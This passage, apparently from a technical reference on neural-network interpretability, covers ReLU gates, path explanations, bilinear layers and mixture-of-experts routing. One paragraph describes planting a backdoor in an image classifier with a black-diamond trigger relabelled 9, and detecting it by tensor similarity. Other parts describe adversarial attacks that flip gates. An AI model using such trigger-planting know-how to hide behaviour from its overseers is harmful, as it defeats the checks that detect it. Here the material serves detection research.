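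Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, instead designed a network that is equivalent to a much smaller tree. In its simplest form each layer has one ReLU unit, which receives the input and the outputs of all the earlier units. The prediction depends only on which gates are on, so it is constant within each pattern. In one of their examples, the first two units have the pre-activations

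$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2 + 1, \qquad z_2 = -4x_1 + x_2 + 4 + 4\,\text{ReLU}(z_1).$$

When the first gate is off, the second gate tests whether $-4x_1 + x_2 + 4 \ge 0$. When the first gate is on, the extra term changes this test to $-3x_2 + 8 \ge 0$. The second unit therefore supplies both second-level splits. In general, $M$ units define a tree with $2^M - 1$ splits and $2^M$ leaves, so 12 units give 4,095 splits.

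On all five molecular datasets that Lee and Jaakkola tested, these networks performed better than three other methods for learning a single tree. On the largest dataset, with 41,127 molecules, they scored 0.728, compared with 0.636 for the best of the other trees, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random forest scored 0.796.

Banerjee and colleagues report that this method fails to find the splits in their orthogonal trees. They don't know why, and they give no score for it. Weight sharing between the units may explain the failure. Every split is a weighted sum of the $M$ units' direct connections to the input, so at most $M$ splits can be orthogonal to one another. In the example, the two second-level tests differ by $4z_1$, which could not happen if all three splits were orthogonal. Representing 15 orthogonal splits requires at least 15 units, and a network with 15 units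 defines a tree with 32,768 leaves. Sharing saves a great many weights when the splits are related, but the splits in these trees were designed to be unrelated.

### Label boundaries and easy regions

Gates can be attracted to label boundaries even if, as Lorik and colleagues found, more paths are active where the target is simple. The attraction concerns where a gate's hyperplane lies, while the finding about active paths concerns the side where the gate is on. A gate could move to the border of an easy region and be on for inputs inside it.

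This seems to have happened on the circle with an easy half and a hard half. Most of the last-layer gates that Lorik and colleagues drew were on in roughly the easy half, so their hyperplanes lay near the border between the halves. The discontinuity coefficient can explain this position even without a sudden jump in the target. In the earlier example with $\sin\theta$ and $\sin 9\theta$, the target averages about 0.64 on the easy half and −0.07 on the hard half. The border therefore has a coefficient of ½ × (0.64 + 0.07) ≈ 0.35, the highest of any line through the center.

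The coefficient is the same whichever side of the hyperplane turns the gate on, so something else must determine the side. One candidate is the stronger learning signal that broad paths get on the easy half. In the tree experiments, the two sides of the root are equally difficult and have the same average label. If this account is right, gates near the root should not turn on consistently for one side, and both sides should have similar numbers of active paths. Banerjee and colleagues don't report path counts, and Lorik and colleagues don't report where the hyperplanes settled in their Fashion-MNIST experiment, so no one has yet checked both predictions on the same network.

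## Explaining single predictions by their active paths

The hyperplanes and trees above describe a network's behavior over its whole input space. To explain a single prediction, such as why an image classifier labeled a photograph a fox, we can hold the gates at their settings for that photograph. A ReLU network then reduces to the linear map plus a constant described earlier, where each input coordinate's coefficient is the sum of the values of the active paths that start at that coordinate.

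These coefficients form the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so each one is the rate at which the output changes with one input coordinate. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights.) Unless the input lies exactly on a boundary, a small enough change to it switches no gate, so the output changes only through the already active paths. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient without listing any paths.

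Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* that two common methods for explaining image classifiers come directly from this full linear map. Saliency shows the map's weights as an image, and input × gradient shows each weight multiplied by the value of its pixel. These products and the constant from the bias paths add up to the network's output.

### Exact but noisy

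In the earlier example network with a single input $x$, the output rises to a peak at $x = 1$ and then falls. At 0.9, only one path from the input is active, with a value of 1, so the slope is 1. At 1.1, a second path with a value of −2 is also active, so the slope is −1. The output is 0.4 at both points. Both slopes are exact where they apply, but they imply opposite effects of the input on nearly the same prediction.

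An image classifier has many gates, so two photographs that look identical can lie on opposite sides of many gate boundaries. This is one reason pictures of the gradient often look like noise. When large positive and negative path values nearly cancel, switching one gate can change the total a lot, which makes the noise worse. Training also does little to stop the map from responding to pixel patterns that never occur in photographs.

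A noisy picture can accurately describe a noisy function. A method that produces clearer pictures may have removed either a distraction or part of what the network computes, so the pictures should be judged by more than how they look.

### Selecting some of the paths

Lim and colleagues keep only paths that support the class in question. They illustrate the idea with a small network that has two inputs:

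$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4), \quad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2 + 2) - 1.$$

A positive $y$ means the positive class. At the point (1, 4), $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 1 and $y$ is 3. The path through $h_1$ has the coefficients (−1, 1) and the path through $h_2$ has (−1, −1), so the full map has (−2, 0). In the full map, $x_2$ seems to have no effect because it raises the output through $h_1$ and lowers it equally through $h_2$. Lim and colleagues consider this a mixed message and explain the prediction by the path through $h_1$ alone, which gives $x_2$ a positive coefficient.

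Their explanation is also more stable. If $x_2$ falls below 3, the gate of $h_2$ closes and the full map changes from (−2, 0) to (−1, 1), but the map for the path through $h_1$ stays the same.

Neither account is right for every question. Small changes in $x_2$ leave the output at 3, as the full map predicts. But setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, an effect of 2, whereas its contribution along the selected path is 4.

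In a larger network, the algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works backward. At each layer it estimates how much each unit raises the target class's score compared with the scores of the other classes, keeps the top few units, and follows only the paths through them. The user chooses how many units to keep per layer and how many layers to treat this way. The remaining layers use their ordinary linear map. Starting from different units in the last hidden layer splits one explanation into several. In a photograph of a fox, one set of paths highlighted the eyes and another an ear. When a network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the paths for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

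Lim and colleagues tested their method by adding and removing pixels. The insertion test starts with a blank image, adds the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network recovers its prediction, so a higher score is better. The deletion test removes those pixels from the original image, and a lower score is better. They used a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The table compares their method with three of the six others they tested. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image.

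| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, deletion | CIFAR-10, insertion | CIFAR-10, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.822 | 0.255 | 0.580 | 0.210 | 0.518 | 0.198 |
| Input × gradient | 0.883 | 0.215 | 0.689 | 0.180 | 0.742 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 | 0.713 | 0.172 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.833 | 0.239 |

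Selecting paths gave the best insertion score of all seven methods on every network, but it never gave the best deletion score and ranked fifth on deletion for CIFAR-10. Selection itself may explain the difference. A few supporting paths can be enough to find pixels that restore a prediction, but removing the prediction requires finding all the evidence for it, including evidence on paths that the algorithm dropped. The scores also depend on the chosen width and depth, so the method can be tuned to the test to some extent.

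The algorithm searches for support for whatever class the user names, so it can find support for a wrong class as well as the right one. It also omits evidence against the named class, so the selected contributions no longer add up to the output.

### Softening the gates

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep all the paths but replace the hard gates with soft ones when computing the gradient. The network makes its prediction as usual, but in the backward pass each ReLU multiplies the signal by the soft gate introduced earlier, with a steepness of $\beta = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$, instead of by 0 or 1. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.1 then passes 42% of the signal, and one with 0.1 passes 58%. Each path counts in proportion to the product of its soft gates. The first version of the paper calls the result an excitation pullback. It treats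 max-pooling similarly, spreading the signal over a patch, whereas the ordinary gradient follows only the largest value.

The soft gate approximates how often the real gate would be on for inputs near a given input. If nearby gates also switch independently, the pullback approximates the average gradient in that neighborhood. In the one-input network, the true slopes are 1 at 0.9 and −1 at 1.1, while soft gates give 0.13 and −0.08. The soft-gate slopes change little as the input crosses the peak, but they don't match the true slopes at those two points.

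Satkiewicz and colleagues first tested the method on ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, all trained on ImageNet. They compared pictures for photographs from five classes, and also changed each photograph in ten steps along the pullback towards a chosen class. Features of that class became visible, whereas the same procedure with ordinary gradients produced barely discernible features. This evidence was entirely visual, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves.

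A later version of the paper adds measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50, VGG11 and a transformer called PVT. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with a pullback in four explanation methods and scored each on five measures of faithfulness, stability and localization. The average score improved in 46 of the 60 comparisons. The step-by-step procedure improved on all five measures in every network. Its infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, fell by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5. PVT's gates are already soft and the method leaves them unchanged, so the PVT results aren't evidence about soft ReLU gates.

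In the step-by-step pictures, ostrich-like necks and beaks also appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. These features show what the network would treat as evidence for an ostrich, but they may not have contributed to its original prediction, which is what the question about the fox concerned.

In the first version of the paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues also hypothesize why the pictures are clear. They suggest that, from some point in training, each input has a stable set of relevant paths, and that the gates open at any moment are a noisy version of this set. If so, the network would behave much like a linear model with fixed features, and the pullback would show that model's decision boundary.

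None of the measurements tests this directly. The researchers downloaded pretrained networks, so they couldn't follow the gates during training. They also didn't construct the linear model and compare its predictions with the network's. The pictures looked similar for a range of softness settings, which they take as support, but averaging over nearby gate patterns would remove noise whether or not a simpler model exists. They also found it harder to get good pictures from a newer set of ResNet50 weights. In the earlier experiment with frozen gates on CIFAR-10, accuracy kept improving as gates were copied from later in training, so any stable set of paths would have to form late.

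### What adversarial training changes

Small changes that switch gates matter for security as well as for explanation. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberately chosen change to an image so that a network misclassifies it, and adversarial training includes such images in the training data. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, compared the two kinds of training in DLGNs, whose hyperplanes one can calculate directly. The main networks had four layers of 128 units, and the data were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack took 40 gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. (Pixels in these datasets usually run from 0 for black to 1 for white.)

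After adversarial training, many hyperplanes lay farther from the images, and an attack switched each gate for fewer images. The hyperplanes were also less aligned with the data's principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. In another experiment, with points in a plane, the hyperplanes again moved away from the data, especially in deeper layers.

How easily an attack can switch a gate depends on how the gate's hyperplane weights the pixels, as well as on the image's distance from it. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, an attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can cross a hyperplane from a distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 if the hyperplane weights all 784 pixels equally, but only from within 0.3 if it depends on a single pixel. Rao and colleagues measured the ordinary distance, which doesn't account for this weighting.

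They also measured how much an attack makes the active paths of different classes overlap. They trained a separate network on each of six pairs of digits and summed the neural path kernel over pairs of images. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, they compared how often the same gates were on for two classes, on a scale where 100 means identical counts.

| Measure on MNIST | Standard, original images | Standard, attacked images | Adversarial training, original images | Adversarial training, attacked images |
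|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path overlap of 1s and 7s (log base 2) | 20.0 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| Gate overlap of 0s and 1s, convolutional | 59.7 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Accuracy, fully connected | 97.7% | 1.6% | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy, convolutional | 98.4% | 0.05% | 97.5% | 78.9% |

The attack multiplied the path overlap between 1s and 7s by about 160 after standard training, but only by about five after adversarial training. Rao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives different classes more distinct sub-networks. Their figures support this only for attacked images. On original images, the overlap between classes was higher after adversarial training for all six pairs of digits. It was also higher for two of the pairs when both images were attacked, but the overlap between an attacked image and an original image of the other class was always lower.

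Adversarial training also made the fully connected network misclassify a third of ordinary digits, so its lower accuracy may explain some of the differences. The convolutional networks give a fairer comparison because their accuracies on original images were almost equal. The attack increased the overlap less after adversarial training in these networks too, by 4 points instead of 18 for 0s and 1s.

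Rao and colleagues also constructed images that reproduced the gates shared by at least 90% of a class's images. The constructed images resembled the class, and the resemblance was sharper when the network had been adversarially trained. When they used the gates from attacked images, the standard network produced noise, but the adversarially trained one still produced recognizable digits. An attack on the standard network seems to open combinations of gates that don't correspond to any digit.

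### A unit can be on and count against the answer

All of this describes which gates are on. In a ReLU network, a gate is on when its unit is active, but an active unit can lower the output as well as raise it. In the one-input network, for example, $h_2$ is active at $x = 3$ and contributes −4 to the output.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in ResNet-50 with a method they call CODEC. They calculated each hidden unit's contribution to the network's highest class score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The simplest way to calculate a contribution is to multiply the unit's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output, which gives the total contribution of the active paths through the unit. They mainly used integrated gradients instead, because local gradients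 are noisy. They then summed the contributions within each channel, which consists of one filter's outputs at every position.

In every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations. Many channels therefore respond to a photograph without having much effect on the prediction. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, so a deep channel's effect was more often mainly positive or mainly negative.

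To find groups of channels that contribute together, CODEC then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of patterns, called modes, and reconstructs each photograph's contributions from a few of them. These modes correlated more closely with ImageNet classes than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Both kinds of mode reconstructed their data about equally well, so fit alone doesn't explain the difference. CODEC's modes include only positive contributions, so they leave out the channels that count against a class, even though the method can detect them.

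### Identical activations, different functions

Even the exact output of every unit doesn't determine what the network would do with a slightly different input. The unit from the start of this reference, with weights 1 and 2 and bias −4, outputs 1 at the point (3, 1). A unit with weights 2 and 3 and bias −8 also outputs 1 there, because 6 + 3 − 8 = 1. Both gates are on, but if the first coordinate rises to 3.1, the first unit outputs 1.1 and the second 1.2.

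Armenta (2026) proves a general version of this in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. Under mild conditions, an arbitrarily small change to a ReLU network's weights can alter the function around a given input while leaving every hidden activation at that input the same. Conversely, the rescaling that preserves path values changes a unit's activation but not the network's function.

The paper proposes recording a knowledge matrix for each input. It has one row per class, one column per input coordinate and a final column for the biases. Each entry in the coordinate columns is the gradient times the input, and each row adds up to the score for its class. For the two units above, the matrices are

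$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows add up to 1 but differ because the functions differ. Armenta acknowledges that input × gradient with a bias term gives the same numbers. He adds a proof that these numbers determine the function near the input, provided that no coordinate is zero and the input isn't on a gate boundary. Two networks that compute the same function there also have the same matrix, even if their architectures differ.

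A network's weights and its gate pattern together determine the linear map completely, but the matrix doesn't contain the gate pattern. Reordering the units in a layer reorders the pattern without changing the function, so a pattern is meaningful only with a particular network's weights. Comparing the raw gate patterns of two separately trained networks is therefore of little use.

The matrix also shows why explanations can change suddenly when predictions don't. In the network with one input, the matrix approaches (1, −0.5) as $x$ approaches 1 from below and (−1, 1.5) from above, and both pairs add up to 0.5. Armenta proves in general that when a ReLU's gate switches, any jumps in the entries cancel within each row.

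The extra information in the matrices didn't make them more useful in practice. Armenta used them to detect adversarial images for AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, but the activations of the last hidden layer did better with five of six detectors and against all 16 attacks. An attempt to use the matrices to find changes that would alter a prediction failed in all 54 trials. For a photograph of standard size and 1,000 classes, a knowledge matrix has about 150 million entries, so an exact record of one prediction can be as hard to read as a list of paths.

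### Forcing a gate off

Suppose a gate is on for 95% of spider photographs and 5% of others. With that same correlation, the unit could raise the spider score, lower it, or barely change it because its outgoing weights are tiny. Forcing the gate off and running the network again distinguishes these cases, because the score falls in the first, rises in the second and stays almost the same in the third.

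An intervention can also reveal effects that don't show up in the active paths. In the one-input network at $x = 3$, forcing off the gate of $h_2$ raises the output from 0.5 to 4.5, which matches its contribution of −4. At $x = 1.75$ the output unit's gate is off, so no path is active and every contribution is zero. Forcing $h_2$ off there opens the output unit's gate and raises the output from 0 to 1.25. So $h_2$ was keeping the output at zero, even though it was on no active path.

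In a DLGN this difference disappears. The gates come from a separate network, so forcing one off in the value network does not affect the others. The output changes by exactly the total contribution of the removed paths.

Rao and colleagues forced off gates in this way, ranking them by their hyperplanes' median distance from the images. After adversarial training, forcing off the gates with the largest distances significantly reduced accuracy on both attacked and original images. They conclude that these gates are important for resisting attacks, but the loss of accuracy on original images suggests that the gates matter for classification in general. The ranking may also explain part of the result, because the paper's distance formula is positive on the side where a gate is on. If the ranking used the formula as written, the top gates were on for most images, while gates at the bottom would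 often have been off anyway.

Forcing off a single gate can also have no effect because another unit does the same job, so it is useful to test groups. Melander and colleagues removed the channels that ranked highest for a class in their modes. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only the chosen class. The first test shows that the network needs these channels for that class, and the second shows that they are enough without the other channels in that layer.

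They repeated the tests with many classes and with channels chosen by activation instead. Eliminating a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution. Contributions also worked better than activations in a vision transformer, although removal was less effective there than in ResNet-50. A contribution calculated from gradients is a prediction of what removal would do, and the example at $x = 1.75$ shows that such a prediction can fail, though Melander and colleagues describe contributions themselves as causal. Removal can also mislead, because forcing many channels to zero may put the network in a state that no real photograph produces. Measuring accuracy on other classes is therefore an important control, since general damage would lower it too.

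## Gates and expert routing in language models

Most current language models use gated linear units instead of ReLUs, so their units don't simply turn on and off. Many also have routers, which act as larger gates by sending each piece of text through a few sub-networks and skipping the others.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token by a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to these numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both kinds of gate are in the feed-forward network.

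### Gated linear units

A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a smooth function, and multiplies the results. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a whole layer of these units as

$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \phi(Vx)\big).$$

$W$ and $V$ contain the weights of the two sums, $\phi$ is the smooth function, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $P$ contains the output weights. A common choice for $\phi$ is Swish, also known as SiLU, which multiplies its input by a soft gate:

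$$\text{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the sum that skips Swish is 3. If the other sum is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the unit outputs 3 × 1.76 = 5.28. If the other sum is −1, the output is −0.81, and if it is −5, the output is −0.10. A strongly negative input to Swish brings the output close to zero, but the output is exactly zero only when one of the two sums is zero. An activation pattern for these units would therefore need an arbitrary threshold for counting a unit as on.

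The two sums also play different roles. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows that applying the function to only one of them breaks the symmetry between them. If the sums are 2 and −3, applying Swish to the 2 before multiplying gives −5.28, but applying it to the −3 gives −0.28.

Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, propose treating every standard activation function as a gate. Their formula blends a few straight lines:

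$$y = \sum_k g_k(x)\,(s_k x + c_k),$$

where the gates $g_k$ add up to one. A ReLU is a hard gate that switches between the lines $y = x$ and $y = 0$. SiLU blends the same two lines with a soft gate of steepness 1. The function tanh blends the constants +1 and −1 with a gate of steepness 2, so at $x = 0.5$ the gate is 0.73 and the result is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. These three conversions are exact. GELU, another common smooth function, fits the formula only approximately, with an error below 0.3%.

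Sabih and colleagues converted trained networks, including transformers, and report that the networks maintained their performance without retraining. They are mainly interested in energy-efficient analog hardware, but they also argue that the gates make activation functions easier to interpret. The gates do make the function itself easier to interpret, but they don't show what a trained unit responds to.

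### Bilinear layers

A Swish GLU multiplies its two weighted sums and a soft gate. Without the soft gate, only the product of the two sums remains, and the unit becomes bilinear. If $w$ and $v$ are the unit's two lists of weights, its output is

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j.$$

The numbers $w_i v_j$ form a matrix with one entry for each pair of input coordinates. Stacking the matrices of all the units gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, that describes the layer exactly. Its coefficients are the same for every input, whereas those of a ReLU network change whenever a gate switches.

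To study one output, such as the score for the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues add up the units' matrices in proportion to each unit's weight in that output. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, they can make the result symmetric without changing the function. A symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors $e_i$, which are patterns at right angles to one another, and the output becomes

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2,$$

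where the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly each pattern counts for or against the output.

For example, a unit that computes $x_1 x_2$ has two eigenvectors, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the unit detects that both inputs are present.

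Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. It combined words such as "not" with features for negative sentiment, and made positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. The circuit had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A sentiment feature without a negation activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects canceled. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the circuit's actual output on inputs where that output was active. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. But in three language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most of the output features they examined, again counting only inputs where the feature was active.

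Their image classifiers allowed a better check of whether the eigenvectors are meaningful. In one task, the label depended on how closely an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. A single eigenvector dominated and matched the target image. In ordinary MNIST classifiers, the leading eigenvectors resembled digits or single strokes, and keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. When the researchers trained without regularization, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels, which revealed overfitting. Only the first task had a known target, so the descriptions of the other eigenvectors are the researchers' interpretations.

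The method has limits in deep language models. It has to start from a meaningful output, and Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on a dataset, so their analysis depends on data as well as the weights. The eigenvectors also have to be orthogonal, but the features a model uses may not be.

### Can bilinear analysis reach existing models?

A bilinear layer costs little in performance. Pearce and colleagues measured the same loss as with a Swish GLU for equal training time, and a slightly higher loss for equal data. But the tensor can't describe a Swish GLU that someone has already trained. In the framework of *CP-MLPs* (2026), the gate function determines which polynomial degrees appear near a given input. For Swish,

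$$\text{Swish}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac14 z^2 - \tfrac{1}{48} z^4 + \dots$$

near zero, so multiplying by the other sum produces terms of degree 2, 3, 5 and higher, while a bilinear layer has only degree 2. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use non-linear gates, so anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a new model.

One alternative is to approximate ordinary feed-forward layers with quadratic functions, which have the same kind of eigenvectors. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives such approximations, but an explanation based on them leaves out whatever the approximation misses. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the original model and uses a separate autoencoder with bilinear units to extract quadratic features from that model's hidden states.

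*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces tensor similarity, a measure that compares two networks from their weights when both are bilinear throughout. Unlike a comparison of gate patterns, it doesn't depend on the order of the units. It equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. With stacked layers, the full tensor would be far too large to store, so the algorithm works through the layers one at a time.

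Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity with a backdoor. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labeled those images 9. The network's behavior on clean images barely changed, so measures based on its outputs missed the backdoor. Tensor similarity detected a change and traced it to class 9. The researchers also applied the measure to a two-layer language model, which is far smaller than the models people use.

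### The geometry of a router

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single feed-forward network with several, called experts. The mixtures of 1991 ran every expert on every input, but modern layers run only the few that a router selects for each token. The router gives expert $i$ the score $r_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the token's hidden state and $r_i$ is a learned weight vector. The layer then runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

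Expert $i$ beats expert $j$ when $r_i \cdot x > r_j \cdot x$, which is the same as

$$(r_i - r_j) \cdot x > 0.$$

This is a half-space of the layer's input, bounded by a hyperplane at right angles to $r_i - r_j$. Expert $i$ comes first where it beats every other expert, so its top-1 region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, like the path regions of a DLGN. (Adding a constant to each score would shift the hyperplanes but leave the regions convex.)

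Suppose three experts have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). At the point (2, 1) their scores are 2, 1 and −3, so expert 1 scores highest. This holds wherever $x_1 > x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 > 0$, a region shaped like a wedge with its corner at the origin.

When the router selects two experts, the inputs that select a particular pair also form a convex region, because each member of the pair must score higher than every expert outside it. But the inputs that select a particular expert, with any partner, do not always form one. In the example, expert 1 ranks second at both (−1, 3), where the scores are −1, 3 and −2, and (−1, −2), where they are −1, −2 and 3. At the midpoint, (−1, 0.5), it ranks last because it scores −1 and the other two experts score 0.5. An expert's region can therefore wrap around inputs that the router sends only to other experts.

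Mixtral-8x7B selects two of eight experts for each token, which allows 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible sets per layer. gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32, which allows 35,960, and OLMoE-1B-7B selects eight of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion. A route therefore contains much more information than the name of one expert, but nobody could label each set individually when there are billions of them.

### Hyperplanes in a learned space

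A DLGN's hyperplanes are in the original input space, so one can list the weight of each pixel. A router's hyperplanes are in the space of hidden states, which the model learned during training. A token's hidden state depends on the earlier text, through attention, and on what the experts in earlier layers added. The rule $(r_i - r_j) \cdot x > 0$ is exact, but translating it into a statement about words would mean tracing all of that computation. Convexity is also less informative for text than for pixels, because the midpoint between two hidden states may be a point that no text ever produces.

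Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use the router's linearity to split the hidden state into a visible part, made of the directions that affect the router's scores for the experts, and a blind part at right angles to them. A router with 32 experts computes only 32 weighted sums of the hidden state, which has roughly 2,900 numbers in gpt-oss-20b, so most of its dimensions are in the blind part. Changing only the blind part can't change which experts the router selects in that layer.

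They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the top-scoring expert from each part. Probes trained on the visible part predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The directions that affect routing change from layer to layer, so a description of a hyperplane in layer 10 doesn't apply to layer 11. In every layer, information about the language, the token itself and its position was mainly in the blind part. The visible part contained almost none of it in the middle layers and more in the earliest and final ones.

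The blind part also predicted the current expert about 67% of the time. It has no influence on that choice and predicts it only because it is correlated with the visible part. So even if a property of the text predicts the route, the router may not be responding to that property.

### The case for nameable experts

Units in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic unit responds to only one. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts contain more monosemantic units than ordinary feed-forward networks, and that a single sentence can describe a whole expert.

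One study tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, by training probes that could use only a few units. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe using a single unit often did almost as well as one using many, whereas probes of ordinary models needed more units. The difference was larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

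The comparison favors the experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert, so these models had many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens its router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, based on the 20 passages in which the expert made its largest contribution to the hidden state and a list of the tokens it made more likely. A second model then read 10 passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which other experts were, and judged which ones fitted the description. For most experts, these judgments scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). The descriptions were usually of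 narrow tasks. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another completed chemical suffixes, and a third handled the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences designed to trigger 30 of the OLMoE experts. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected next word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert with a positive contribution would meet this standard. On sentences written for other experts, the tested expert was absent 80% of the time, but this doesn't show selectivity because an average expert is absent 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is that the router consistently selected the experts for their own sentences.

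### RouterInterp and superposed specialization

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reject the idea that each expert has one coherent subject. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. An expert's micro-domains might all belong to a broad subject such as medicine, but in superposed specialization they are unrelated. For example, one expert in their results responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

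Their method, RouterInterp, uses sparse autoencoders to break each hidden state down into features. Each autoencoder for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, of which it uses 64 or 128 per token, depending on the version. RouterInterp then has three steps:

1. Find the 45 features that do most to get an expert selected.
2. For each feature, collect passages where it is active and the router selects the expert, and others where it is active but the router doesn't.
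3. Give both sets to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which writes a single description of when the router selects the expert.

The first step relies on the routing margin, the expert's score minus the score it must beat to enter the top $k$:

$$m_i(x) = h_i(x) - \tau_i(x).$$

Here $h_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is zero on a routing hyperplane and positive where the router selects expert $i$. RouterInterp multiplies each feature's strength by the rate at which the margin changes along that feature's direction. The product estimates how far removing the feature would move the token back towards the hyperplane. RouterInterp then favors features whose positive effect is larger when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't, and assigns each feature to at most one expert.

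For each expert, Lasy and colleagues tested the description on 15 passages in which the router had selected that expert and 85 in which it hadn't. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the description and judged whether highlighted tokens in each passage matched it. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
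| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp had the highest score in every layer tested, apparently because it groups the evidence by feature. When the language model was instead given whole passages with high router scores, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. They were broad, with a recall of 0.81 but a precision of 0.30. With 64 active features, RouterInterp's descriptions had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.47, so more than half of the passages they picked out were still wrong.

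The study also had two people apply the descriptions to each of 150 passages covering 25 experts. They agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the language model agreed with people 86% of the time, which supports using a model as the judge. However, these figures measure agreement, and the paper doesn't report how often the people predicted the routing correctly.

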